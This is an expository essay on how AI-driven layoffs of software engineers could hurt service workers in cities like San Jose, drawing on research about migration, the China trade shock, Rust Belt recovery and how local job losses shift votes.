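For every 100 jobs a state lost in the first year, about 30 more people were unemployed and 5 had left the labour force. Blanchard and Katz concluded that migration accounted for the other 65. They did not observe any moves, and their method can exaggerate migration because it counts jobs instead of people. A teacher who gives up a second job in a bar reduces the job count by one without leaving the state. When Blanchard and Katz used a household survey, which counts people, the first-year migration figure fell to 40.

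Pay fell too, but so did house prices, so the purchasing power of wages changed little. People seem to have left mainly because they couldn't find work. Their departure returns the unemployment rate to normal but leaves the city's restaurants with permanently fewer customers.

### When people seem to stay put

Later research found much less movement, especially after the China shock. *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks* (Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2023) lists a dozen papers in which local shocks did substantial economic damage but had little or no detectable effect on population. Several concern Chinese imports, and one of these found a clear response only among people aged 25 to 39.

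According to *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, robots and Chinese imports both eliminated many American factory jobs, but only robots caused a sizeable fall in local population. The paper attributes the difference to job losses outside manufacturing, which robots caused and imports did not. If that is right, the loss of service jobs is itself a major reason people leave, and AI layoffs that spread to restaurants and shops would drive out other workers as well as engineers.

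In *The Persistence of Local Joblessness*, Amior and Manning (2017) followed 722 US commuting zones from 1950 to 2010. They estimated that when employment falls by 10 percent, population falls by 7.0 percent in the first decade and another 1.2 percent in the second. After 20 years, the employment rate is still 1.8 percent lower, or about 1.3 percentage points in a city where 70 percent of adults had jobs.

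They also explain why some places have low employment for much longer than 20 years even though people leave. Places that lose jobs in one period tend to lose more in the next, so the population is always catching up with a falling job count. A single round of AI layoffs would resemble the 10 percent example. If each new generation of AI models displaced more engineers, San Jose would be worse off because its population would never catch up.

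Much of a city's adjustment to job losses comes from fewer people moving in. Amior and Manning found that population changes came largely from differences in how many people arrived, and Monras, in *Economic Shocks and Internal Migration*, found the same. Foreign migrants account for a disproportionate share of the adjustment. Large cities seldom shrink. Of the 50 largest commuting zones in 1950, only Pittsburgh had lost population 60 years later. San Jose draws many of its engineers from abroad, so its first sign of decline might be fewer graduates arriving, which would reduce restaurant business as much as losing the same number of existing customers.

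### Why a standard regression can miss migration

Most studies of migration compare each place's population change with its own job losses. Borusyak and colleagues show that this comparison can badly understate how willing people are to move, because moving also depends on conditions in the places they might move to.

Suppose engineers in Alder, the imaginary software city, would consider moving only to Cedar, another software city. If AI displaces a tenth of the engineers in both, few people leave Alder, because Cedar is no better. A regression that includes only Alder's own losses would make engineers look unwilling to move, even though many would go if Cedar were hiring.

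The problem is worse when people find it hard to change industry, because they then face the same slump wherever they live. Borusyak and colleagues simulated industry shocks using records of Brazilian workers and found that the standard regression underestimated the resulting movement between places by about half. The true gap in American data could be larger or smaller. The flaw has little effect on wage estimates, so the evidence that trade shocks reduced local pay still stands.

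This argument fits software engineers unusually well because their skills are specialised and the places they would normally move to, such as Seattle and Austin, are among the most exposed to AI. A low departure rate from San Jose would therefore not show that its engineers were content to stay.

### Graduates leave more readily

Amior and Manning also estimated the response separately for graduates and non-graduates. The table applies their preferred estimates to a 10 percent fall in each group's employment, following the steps in their 20-year example.

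| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the group's population, first decade | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Employment rate after 10 years | 0.9% lower | 3.3% lower |
| Further fall in population, second decade | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Employment rate after 20 years | About normal | 1.8% lower |

Graduates thus recover almost completely within a decade, largely by living elsewhere, while non-graduates are still worse off after two decades. The gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because a city's graduate population also falls when fewer of its young people get degrees. Also, under one of Amior and Manning's alternative methods, non-graduates responded more strongly to past job losses than graduates did.

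People aged 25 to 44 move more readily than older workers, who more often stop working and stay where they are. A 55-year-old engineer who owns a house in Cupertino may retire early there, while a 28-year-old who rents can leave when the lease ends.

*What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports that migration between counties fell sharply from 1985 to 2019 among Americans aged 25 to 55, both with and without college degrees, although graduates still moved more. Half of recent graduates stay in the metropolitan area where they went to college.

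Economists disagree about whether the decline in migration has also made people less likely to move in response to local shocks. Foschi and colleagues (2025) found that population change explains about 60 percent of a regional employment gain after five years, and that this response has not weakened since the 1950s. It was strongest among people aged 20 to 35. Kovak (2025) objects that a constant share can hide a decline in the number of people who move. Suppose a pay rise once attracted six newcomers for every four residents who started working. If it now attracts three newcomers for every two residents who start working, migration still accounts for 60 percent of the new workers, but only half as many people move.

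### What keeps low-paid workers in declining cities

Low-paid workers are usually thought to stay because moving is harder for them. Notowidigdo (2020), in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, argues that falling rents and rising public assistance, such as food stamps, also give them reason to stay in declining cities. Lower rents matter more to people who spend a large share of their income on housing.

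If a waiter spends 40 percent of his pay on rent and an engineer spends 25 percent, a 10 percent fall in rents is worth 4 percent of pay to the waiter and 2.5 percent to the engineer. Notowidigdo estimated that public assistance explains more of the gap in migration between graduates and other workers than this difference in housing costs does. He also estimated that the costs of moving were modest and about the same for both groups. These estimates depend on a model that treats everyone as a renter and assumes that graduates and other workers react similarly when a city's parks, schools or safety get worse.

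Notowidigdo also found, in data on 215 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2000, that cities grow more easily than they shrink. Where strong job growth was predicted, each additional percentage point of growth raised population by about 3.8 percent over a decade. Where job losses were predicted, an additional percentage point of loss had no detectable effect on population.

Housing explains most of this difference. Builders add homes when a city grows, but those homes remain when it declines, and their rents fall until people want to live in them. If high moving costs also slowed a city's decline, house prices would rise more after good shocks than they fell after bad ones, but Notowidigdo found no such pattern.

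The coal counties of Appalachia are an exception, because they lost more people in the bust than they had gained in the boom. But they were small and dependent on mining, so the metropolitan areas Notowidigdo studied are a better guide to San Jose.

Falling rents may do less to keep people in San Jose than they did in the cities Notowidigdo studied. San Jose's rents are so high that even after a 20 percent fall, an unemployed cook could probably still save money by leaving. Cooks and cleaners without legal status, who can't claim most public benefits, would have even less reason to stay. When house prices fall, low-paid homeowners lose equity that would have paid for a move.

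### Ten thousand displaced engineers

Suppose the million-job city from the earlier estimate has 50,000 unemployed residents, and AI displaces 10,000 engineers who each spent $60,000 a year on local services. If they all stay and live on savings, they might halve that spending, and if they all leave, the city loses all of it. As before, each service job needs $100,000 of revenue, and laid-off service workers cut their own local spending, so every $100,000 the engineers withdraw eventually eliminates 1.25 jobs. The table assumes that every service worker who loses a job stays and looks for another.

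| | All stay on savings | All leave |
|---|---|---|
| Local service spending the engineers withdraw | $300 million | $600 million |
| Service jobs lost | 3,750 | 7,500 |
| Unemployed residents | 63,750 | 57,500 |
| Unemployment rate (4.8% before) | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Homes vacated | None | Up to 10,000 |
| Yearly sales tax from the engineers, at 9% on $20,000 each | $18 million | None |

Unemployment is lower if all the engineers leave than if they all stay, even though the city loses twice as many service jobs. The unemployment rate alone would therefore make their departure look less harmful. These two cases are extremes. If 40 to 65 percent of the engineers left in the first year, in line with Blanchard and Katz's two estimates, the city would lose about 5,300 to 6,200 service jobs.

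Engineers who stay can help or hurt service workers, depending on whether they apply for local jobs. If they all live on savings until another software job comes up, 3,750 service workers are looking for jobs, compared with 7,500 if all the engineers leave. But if more than about 38 percent of the engineers apply for jobs in shops, schools and restaurants, service workers face more competition than if all the engineers had left. This becomes more likely as savings run out. An engineer who takes a local job at half the old pay can keep spending $30,000 a year on local services, but also fills a job that somebody else could have had.

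Departures help service workers who rent by lowering rents. If 10,000 vacated homes pushed rents down by 5 percent, a waiter paying $2,500 a month would save $1,500 a year. That would make up little of the loss for a waiter who had lost a $40,000 job, and landlords and homeowners would have less to spend. Engineers also seldom move alone. A spouse who works as a nurse leaves a job opening for someone else, but local shops lose the spending from a second income.

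The state loses most of the engineers' income tax whether they leave or stay, because those who stay have little taxable pay. Property tax is less predictable. California raises a home's assessed value by no more than 2 percent a year until the owner sells. When an engineer who bought 20 years ago sells and leaves, the tax on that house can therefore rise even in a falling market.

### The forecast for Rochester and Savannah

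Labour economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy expect graduates displaced by AI to move to smaller, less exposed cities. Jayakumar (2024) reproduces a summary of their paper, *Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?*, in *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America*. Abrahams and Levy used existing exposure ratings to map the effects of language models and found that coastal cities with many graduates were the most exposed. They based their forecast on the history of the Rust Belt, where many workers moved to cities with more work and others got degrees as manufacturing employment declined after 1980.

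To find the likely destinations, Abrahams and Levy looked for larger metropolitan areas with low exposure, many graduates and affordable housing. The Rochester Beacon lists the 23 that qualified, including Rochester and Buffalo in New York, Savannah in Georgia, Milwaukee, Toledo, New Orleans and Houston. According to Augusta Business Daily's *Simon Says*, they also treated recent population growth as a possible early sign of where people will go. Augusta, Georgia, ranked second. Its population grew by 3.0 percent between 2022 and 2023, and 35.2 percent of its people are graduates, about the national average.

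Abrahams told Business Report, in *Will AI take jobs away from Baton Rouge professionals?*, that a city's mix of industries changes much more slowly than people do, which is why the forecast has people moving. But this also weakens the forecast, because a displaced engineer who moved to Toledo would find cheap housing but few openings in software. Toledo's low exposure score reflects how few programmers and analysts it has, and doesn't mean that a programmer would be safer there. A displaced San Jose waiter would benefit more from moving to Toledo, where restaurant customers are less likely to lose their jobs. But service workers, who have the most to gain from low-exposure cities, are the least likely to move.

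The criteria also conflict, because graduates like to live near other graduates, but places with many graduates tend to have a lot of work exposed to AI. GlobeSt's *University Cities Emerge as Hidden Hotspots for AI Driven Displacement* (2026) notes that in smaller university towns even a modest number of lost jobs is a large share of the local economy. Requiring both low exposure and a high share of graduates rules out places like Ann Arbor and Ithaca.

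Some firms have already moved to cities on the list. The Star's *How AI could reshape the economic geography of America* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two start-ups in Chattanooga, Tennessee. One, which helps truckers find parking, moved from Miami because Chattanooga has a cluster of freight companies. The other, a shipping marketplace with 26 staff, moved from San Diego partly for Chattanooga's investors, and finds it easier to recruit there. These examples suggest that mid-sized cities can attract technology work in industries where they are already strong, though neither firm moved because AI had displaced its workers.

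### What recent evidence implies for the forecast

Augusta's growth in 2022–2023 came too early for AI to have caused much of it. Cheap housing would have attracted people anyway, and could keep attracting them without any AI layoffs. There is also little sign that people are leaving the most exposed places in large numbers. Rents were rising quickly in San Francisco in 2026, and San Jose was adding jobs. If displaced engineers are leaving, housing demand from other people is more than replacing theirs. The Star also reports that Abrahams and Levy themselves consider the exposed cities among the most resilient in the country.

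Americans move much less often now than they did when workers left the Rust Belt, so a forecast based on that migration probably overestimates how many people will leave.

Mortgages also discourage some moves, because many homeowners borrowed at about 3 percent in 2020 and 2021, before rates rose. A 30-year loan of $600,000 costs about $2,530 a month at 3 percent and $3,600 at 6 percent, so an owner who sells and borrows the same amount elsewhere pays over $1,000 more a month. This mainly deters moves between expensive cities, such as from San Jose to Seattle. An engineer who needs to borrow only $200,000 in Rochester would pay about $1,200 a month at 6 percent, less than half the old payment.

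Falling house prices can also make it harder for owners to move, since selling in a slump leaves less money for a home elsewhere, and some owners may owe more than their house is worth. Amior and Manning tested whether house prices affected population in 248 commuting zones after accounting for employment, and found little effect. Their data run from 1960 to 2010, so they don't cover the recent gap between old and new mortgage rates.

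Destination cities can also absorb only a limited number of people. Digital Planet's middle scenario puts 3.6 million people's jobs at risk in the main knowledge industries. If a tenth of those people moved to the 23 cities, each city would receive about 15,700 workers on average, plus their families. The Rochester Beacon column argues that the region should make it easier to add housing, because affordability is one of its main attractions. Newcomers would also create service jobs. An engineer who spent $30,000 a year on local services in Rochester would support at least as many jobs as the same spending did in San Jose, because Rochester's rents and wages are lower. Some of the service jobs that San Jose lost would in effect move to Rochester, though mostly different people would hold them.

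### If demand for graduates falls everywhere

Moving helps a displaced graduate only if another city has better work. Blanchard and Katz measured each state against the national average, so their account explains how people leave a state that is doing worse than others, but not what they do when every state is doing badly.

If job losses were proportional to Brookings' exposure figures, the share of jobs lost in the average metropolitan area would be about four fifths of the share lost in San Jose. A laid-off shoe worker in the 1990s could move to one of the many places with no exposure to Chinese imports, but every American city has some exposure to AI.

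*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Generative AI can't have started that rise, but a laid-off analyst faces a weaker job market whatever the cause. Abrahams and Levy predict that demand for four-year college degrees will fall, which is hard to reconcile with their forecast that smaller cities will have good jobs for the graduates who move there.

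AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* raises the possibility that less exposed places will fall further behind because agglomeration effects will keep drawing talent and investment to the coastal hubs. The AI companies in San Francisco fit that view better than they fit the forecast for Rochester. If so, young engineers might keep moving to the Bay Area even as older ones lose their jobs there.

In that case many displaced engineers would stay where they are, because no other city offers them anything better. San Jose's restaurants would keep more of their customers at first, as in the left-hand column of the table. As savings ran out, the city's restaurants and shops would lose some of that business, and former engineers would apply for the same jobs as waiters and shop assistants.

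## How long the damage lasts

After most of the local shocks that economists have tracked long enough to tell, the share of residents with jobs was still lower than elsewhere ten or even twenty years later. In some places, though, the number of jobs had recovered by then.

### After the imports stopped growing

The China shock is useful for studying recovery because the shock itself ended. China's manufacturing exports grew 8.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's between 2001 and 2010, but 0.4 points a year slower between 2010 and 2018. Growing imports therefore can't explain damage that continued after 2010.

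Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared commuting zones with more and less exposure to Chinese imports up to 2019. They estimated that the imports reduced the share of people with factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the actual fall. Other work replaced few of these jobs, so the overall employment rate fell by about 1.3 points, and the gap was still there in 2019. Incomes in the exposed places fell too, and government payments replaced only a small part of the loss. Shoppers everywhere gained from cheaper goods, but *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a research summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that 6.3 percent of Americans still ended up with lower real incomes.

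Other shocks had smaller effects that also lasted a long time. In places that depended on coal, employment rates remained low more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980. Ten years after the Great Recession officially ended, employment rates were still lower in the places it had hit harder. This result extends earlier work by the economist Danny Yagan. In one respect the recession is the closer precedent for a waiter in San Jose, because household spending cuts caused much of the local damage.

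Blanchard and Katz found that unemployment in American states returned to normal within five to seven years. The employment rate can take longer to recover, partly because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, even though they still don't have jobs.

Autor and colleagues found some support for two explanations of why the damage lasted. Many of the factory towns had few of the graduates that growing industries wanted to hire. Many also specialised in a narrow set of industries, so decline fed on itself once it began, as weakening agglomeration effects would predict. San Jose has plenty of graduates, but it depends heavily on one group of related industries.

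### More jobs, but fewer residents in work

Much of the same team later found that the number of jobs in these places did recover. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records that follow nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. The records identify each person's employer, pay and location, so the researchers could track a place separately from the people who worked there at the start.

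The table gives estimates for a commuting zone one standard deviation above average in exposure to Chinese imports. The job figures are per 100,000 working-age residents in 2000, and all changes are relative to a zone with average exposure.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −800 | −1,400 |
| Other jobs | +500 | +3,500 |
| All jobs | −300 | +2,100 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |

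Factory jobs kept disappearing throughout the period. Other jobs began to grow quickly after 2010, and most of the catching up happened after 2014. By 2019 the exposed places had gained more jobs than the rest, but a smaller share of their residents were employed.

The employment rate stayed low because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. Suppose that 75,000 of the 100,000 residents had jobs in 2000. If the zone gains 2,100 jobs and its employment rate falls from 75 to 74 percent, it must have about 104,200 working-age residents. This increase of about 4 percent fits the researchers' separate estimate that exposure raised the working-age population by 3 to 5 percent.

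Population growth alone would produce most of the growth in jobs outside factories. About 10,600 of the 75,000 jobs in the example are in factories. If the other 64,400 only kept pace with the population, they would grow by about 2,700, which leaves 800 of the 3,500 added jobs to explain. The local multiplier implies that losing factory jobs should destroy service jobs, but a permanent loss of service jobs would have made this remainder negative. A multiplier measured five or ten years after a shock may therefore be a poor guide to the twentieth year.

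More than half of the gains outside manufacturing were in health care and education. The next largest were in shops, especially supermarkets, and then in restaurants and other leisure businesses. Women took nearly three quarters of the net new jobs, and graduates took more than nine tenths. Even so, 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs whose pay, adjusted for inflation, would have been in the bottom third of American earnings in 2000, and only 6 percent was in jobs whose pay would have been in the top third. More than two thirds of the additional graduate jobs were in industries that pay comparable workers less than average.

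### Why a city can recover when its displaced workers do not

Most of the new workers had been children in 2000 or were immigrants taking their first recorded American job. Factory workers who switched to other work in the same area account for less than 6 percent of the growth in non-factory jobs. A city's job count can therefore exceed its old level while the people who were laid off stay worse off.

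People who had factory jobs in 2000 were more likely to be out of work in 2010 if their zone was more exposed to imports. In a zone one standard deviation above average in exposure, about ten more of every 1,000 were out of work than in an average zone. By 2019, most of the factory workers had found work again, and the gap had narrowed to about three. In the exposed zone, 25 more of every 1,000 had non-factory jobs in the same area, 12 fewer had factory jobs there, and 16 fewer worked in another area. Exposure also left them with worse jobs, as workers who started in the middle third of earners were more likely to drop into the bottom third and less likely to reach the top.

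Autor and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, an explanation for how a place that sells less to the rest of the country can support more jobs. Many former factory workers stayed and retired on federal pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. Federal money then paid for nurses and carers in the town, much as customers elsewhere had once paid for its furniture. Immigrants and young graduates filled many of those jobs, and their children needed teachers. Care and teaching take a lot of labour for each dollar spent, so employment could rise while average income fell.

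If this explanation is right, San Jose would wait longer for the same kind of recovery. A factory worker who was 55 in 2000 qualified for Medicare in 2010, just as jobs in the exposed places began to recover. A 40-year-old engineer who loses a job in 2027 will not qualify until 2052. Until then, the engineer's household has to live on savings or lower pay, neither of which brings federal health spending into the city.

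The new jobs also did little for workers without degrees. In the exposed zones, employment among non-graduates, relative to the initial population, did not catch up with that in other places until 2019. A waiter who lost a job early in the slump might have found work at a supermarket, but most of the new jobs in hospitals and schools went to people with different qualifications.

The study also counts people who left jobs outside manufacturing, and they made up about nine tenths of the extra exits from employment that remained in 2019. The researchers attribute those exits to immigrants returning to their home countries, whom the records can't distinguish from people out of work, so the exits may not show that lost factory pay led to service job losses. But the researchers don't say why the immigrants left, and a shortage of restaurant and cleaning work could be one reason.

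### Former factory cities that recovered

Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli (2023), in *The World's Rust Belts*, looked at a longer period and more countries. They studied 1,993 cities in six countries, starting from the year when each country's factory employment peaked, which was 1970 in Britain and the United States, 1980 in France and Italy, and 1990 in Germany and Japan. They defined former manufacturing hubs as the third of each country's cities where factories provided the largest share of jobs in that year. They counted a hub as fully recovered if its total employment grew at least as fast as its country's average between the peak and 2010.

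By this measure, 34 percent of the hubs recovered. The recovery rate was highest in Germany, at 47 percent, and lowest in the United States, at 17 percent. Among the fifth of American cities that depended most on factories, only 6 percent recovered.

The measure is relative, so an American hub could add jobs every decade and still not count as recovered if the rest of the country grew faster. It also does not show who got the new jobs. Some of the recovered hubs may have resembled the places hurt by Chinese imports, where newcomers benefited more than laid-off workers.

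Employment grew faster in cities with more graduates. Among cities with the same initial share of manufacturing, each extra percentage point of graduates in the peak year went with employment growth 2.95 points higher per decade. The average city had only 4.3 percent graduates at the time, so one point was a large difference. Graduates may have moved to cities already expected to grow, so the researchers predicted each city's share of graduates from the driving distance to the nearest college that had existed at least 20 years before the peak. Without that step, the estimate is only about one point. The larger figure may partly reflect the colleges themselves, which employ people and attract research money whether or not their graduates stay.

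In 1970, factories provided 35 percent of jobs in Columbus, Ohio, and 39 percent in Toledo. Over the next four decades, employment in Toledo fell by 13 percent a decade relative to the national average, while Columbus, the home of Ohio State University, grew slightly faster than average. Abrahams and Levy expect graduates displaced by AI to move to cities including Toledo.

American hubs had unusually few graduates compared with the rest of the country. Gagliardi and colleagues calculated that if graduates had been spread evenly across cities within each country, 30 percent of American hubs would have recovered instead of 17 percent.

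### The argument that software cities will adapt well

The Economic Innovation Group expects AI to do less lasting damage than Chinese imports did, partly because of the kinds of people and places it would affect. The group compares the 5 percent of workers most exposed to Chinese imports, about 6 million people, with the roughly 27 percent of the workforce in occupations where AI could do at least half of the tasks.

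Most workers exposed to imports had at most a high school education, while most workers exposed to AI have a bachelor's degree. Six percent of the workers exposed to imports had an advanced degree, compared with 18 percent of those exposed to AI. About a third of the workers exposed to imports were in the top third of earners, compared with 43 percent of those exposed to AI and nearly two thirds of those in the few occupations where AI could do at least 90 percent of the tasks.

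The China shock did much less harm to high-paid workers than to low-paid ones. Over 16 years, low-paid factory workers in the most exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings compared with similar workers in other industries. Those in the middle lost much less, and the highest-paid third lost essentially nothing. High earners moved early to other firms and industries, while low earners tended to stay until their employer made mass layoffs. Similarly, Yagan found that after the Great Recession, the people with the highest initial earnings were the least likely to be out of work in 2015.

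The group makes the same argument about places. Cities with educated residents tend to grow faster, which raises local demand. They also tend to produce more entrepreneurs, who find new uses for idle workers and buildings. The places most exposed to the China shock had fewer graduates than average, while those most exposed to AI have far more. Results for former manufacturing hubs support this part of the argument.

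### Do the precedents fit engineers and waiters?

High earners did well in the China shock because they could move to industries that the imports did not affect, where most Americans worked. An accountant at a shoe factory could become an accountant at a hospital or a bank. AI affects occupations across industries, and it can write code for a hospital or a bank as well as for a software firm. A displaced programmer who changes employers may therefore face the same competition again, and one who changes occupations loses much of the value of past experience.

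Studies of places are also less reassuring about well-paid factory workers than studies of industries. Autor and colleagues found that in exposed places, employment among factory workers in the top third of earners fell noticeably during the first decade, though less than among other factory workers. Those who lost top-third jobs did not move into lower-paid ones, and their employment had almost recovered by 2019 because they eventually found well-paid work again. In the years before they did, local restaurants and shops would have been without some of their best customers.

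The top third is also a broad group. In 2000 it included 46 percent of all factory workers and 40 percent of those without a college degree. Results for this group reflect experienced machinists as much as engineers, and few of its members earned close to a senior programmer's salary in San Jose. The results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly someone earning $200,000 a year would find another job at that level.

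#### How educated cities recovered

Educated cities recovered mainly through growth in the kind of work that AI can now do. They lost factory jobs at least as fast as other cities, but their employment grew faster in knowledge-intensive services, which include research, finance, telecommunications and education. In American and British cities, the only ones with detailed enough data, each extra percentage point in the graduate share raised job growth in these services by about 4.3 percentage points a decade. That estimate is imprecise, and Gagliardi and colleagues found no clear effect on other services.

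Pittsburgh is their main example. It lost its steel mills, but its universities helped it attract research, robotics and technology firms, and Google, Apple and Uber have offices there. San Jose made a similar change on a larger scale. Its computer hardware industry left it highly exposed to Chinese imports, but well-paid work outside manufacturing grew so fast that Autor and colleagues excluded the area from their analysis as an outlier.

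In the two decades before factory employment peaked, cities with many graduates grew no faster than cities with few. They grew faster only afterwards, when the expanding industries happened to need graduates. If AI takes over much of the work in software, finance and research, the next industries to expand may need fewer graduates, and San Jose's educated workforce would then protect it less than Pittsburgh's did.

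Some graduate work would probably survive. In the places hit by Chinese imports, hospitals and schools provided much of the job growth and employed many of the additional graduates. Displaced engineers could retrain as nurses or teachers, but they would earn less and so support fewer other jobs.

#### The workers who lose their jobs indirectly

The Economic Innovation Group's comparison covers people whose tasks AI could do, but not the waiters, cleaners and shop assistants who would lose work because those people spend less. These service workers earn much less than engineers, so on the group's own evidence they would tend to recover slowly. In more than 80 years of census data, the unemployment rate among the least educated third of workers has usually been at least double the rate among the most educated third.

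A waiter earning $40,000 a year would lose about $48,000 over 16 years if they suffered the same proportional loss as a low-paid worker in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports. That average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who were laid off probably lost more. But a waiter may recover faster than a laid-off shoe worker did, because a waiter's skills are useful in any restaurant, hotel or canteen, and a shoe worker's were useful mainly in an industry that was disappearing.

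Displaced engineers' ability to find new work helps local waiters only if it keeps well-paid people in the city. In statistics on displaced engineers, a new job in Texas would count as a recovery just like one in San Jose, but only the San Jose job brings a customer back to local restaurants.

### New work and faster growth

Earlier job losses can also be too pessimistic a guide to AI's effects. AI that displaced large numbers of workers would make the economy more productive, and the Economic Innovation Group expects the resulting growth to create demand for other kinds of labour. Chinese imports made many goods cheaper, but the national gains were small. If AI's gains are much larger, people will have more money to spend on things that still need human workers, such as restaurant meals and haircuts.

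Entirely new work may also appear. A 1970 forecast that counted only the jobs at risk in Pittsburgh's steel mills would have missed the robotics and software firms that later hired the city's graduates. A forecast for San Jose that counts only the jobs AI can do today could miss future employers in the same way.

The group also thinks the government could fight a frighteningly large shock more easily than a small one, because the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates in response to nationwide job losses but not to losses in a few furniture towns. A shortage of data centres and computing equipment, whose prices have been rising at the fastest rate since 1959, should slow the spread of AI and give workers more time to adjust.

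These replies are stronger for the country than for a single city. New work may appear somewhere else, and growth helps San Jose's restaurants only if people nearby receive some of the income. San Francisco's AI boom has so far brought investment much faster than jobs. Lower interest rates would also depend on the national economy. If AI displaced many engineers in a dozen cities while the rest of the economy boomed, the Federal Reserve would have little reason to cut rates, and the software cities would be in much the same position as the furniture towns.

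A slower spread of AI could help or hurt. Losing 2 percent of a city's engineering jobs each year for ten years gives people more time to retrain than losing 20 percent at once. But Amior and Manning found that cities struggle to catch up when job losses continue.

Even a full recovery may come too late for many of the people who need it. The places that Chinese imports hit hardest took more than a decade to regain the jobs they had lost. If San Jose took as long to recover, a waiter laid off there at 45 would be at least 55 before the city had as many jobs as before, and would then be competing for them with much younger workers.

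## What local job loss does to votes and to AI governance

American towns that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports later elected more conservative politicians, and studies of industrial robots in the United States and Western Europe found shifts in the same direction. Cities that depend on software jobs have different politics, so they may react differently. Their reaction will influence what governments do for people who lose their jobs, and whether the help goes mainly to engineers or also reaches waiters and hairdressers.

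### Chinese imports and American elections

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared congressional districts by how much Chinese imports had grown in their local industries. District boundaries often cut across commuting zones, so the researchers divided the country into 3,772 overlaps of one county and one district, and assigned each the import growth of its commuting zone. They used a shift-share design to isolate the growth that came from China's own rising exports.

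The main comparison is between a district more exposed to imports than three quarters of the country and one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 23 points.

Republicans' share of the vote in exposed districts fell by about half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. They seem to have gained votes in closely fought districts and lost them in districts that one party already held safely.

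Turnout also rose by 2.6 points more in exposed districts than in less exposed ones. Donations rose by about 35 percent more from people at the liberal end of the spectrum and about 23 percent more from people at the conservative end, with no clear change among moderates. Moderate Democrats lost the most ground in elections.

These effects took years to appear. Exposure to Chinese imports made no difference to which party won House seats in 2004, 2006 or 2008, although most of the growth in those imports had happened by then. A difference appeared in 2010, when many conservatives from the Tea Party movement entered Congress, and it lasted until at least 2016.

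The direction of the shift depended on a county's racial and ethnic makeup. In counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic whites, exposure helped conservative Republicans. In the other counties it helped liberal Democrats, whose chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points by 2016, almost entirely at the expense of moderates in their own party. Only 281 of the 3,772 pieces were in the second group, and the researchers warn that splitting the data makes chance findings more likely.

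In presidential elections, the more exposed county moved 0.9 points towards the Republican candidate between 2000 and 2008, and about 1 point between 2000 and 2016. Che and colleagues had earlier found the opposite for elections between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues reply that the earlier work covers a different period and mixes elections with and without a sitting president running. If both results are right, the party that gains from a shock may depend on who is in power and what the candidates offer.

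Import competition changed policy more evenly across parties than it changed how people voted. Feigenbaum and Hall, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that it made House members from both safe Democratic and safe Republican districts more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was about twice as large in competitive districts. Members of Congress from software cities might likewise start voting for limits on AI well before any seats change hands.

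### Robots and votes

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) estimated how much robot use grew in each American commuting zone between 2011 and 2015 and compared it with the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 2012 and 2016. A more exposed county moved 1.3 points further towards Donald Trump than a less exposed one. The gap was 0.4 points after they adjusted for population, industry and trade and compared only counties in the same state. It rose to 0.9 points when they used each zone's industries in 1980 to isolate outside shocks.

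Autor and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Frey and colleagues calculate the same outcome if the increase in robots had been 95 percent smaller. But Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so almost any influence worth a percentage point could have decided the election. With the smaller estimate of the robots' effect, Clinton would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won.

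In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016 and found that voters in places more exposed to robots moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties.

They also estimated each person's exposure, meaning how likely that person would have been to work in an occupation that robots can take over. They based this on the person's age, gender and education, and on the jobs that similar people used to hold in the region. The measure therefore covers both a worker dismissed from a car plant and a young man who can't get a job there because it has stopped hiring.

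*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports that the gap between the more and less exposed groups was 3.5 percentage points, while average support for those parties was only about 5 percent.

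Each row of the table compares a place or person at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| Shock | Outcome | Difference in the change or level |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, US, 2002–2010 | Chance of electing a Republican to the House | +11.8 points |
| Chinese imports, US, 2002–2010 | Republican share of the House vote | −0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Chinese imports, US, 2000–2016 | Republican share of the presidential vote | +1.0 point |
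| Robots, US, 2012–2016 | Republican share of the presidential vote | +0.4 to +1.3 points |
| Robots, Western Europe, late 1990s–2016 | Chance of voting for the radical right | +3.5 points |

The American estimates use election results for whole counties or districts, which combine the votes of laid-off factory workers, shop assistants who lost their jobs indirectly, and people who were unaffected. The estimates therefore can't show which of these groups changed how they voted.

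### Why job losses change votes

One explanation is that residents compete for public money when there is less of it. Autor and colleagues note that import competition meant more people needed government payments, while it cut local tax revenue and house prices. They suggest that many white voters saw conservative Republicans as defending their share, while many minority voters looked to liberal Democrats to defend theirs.

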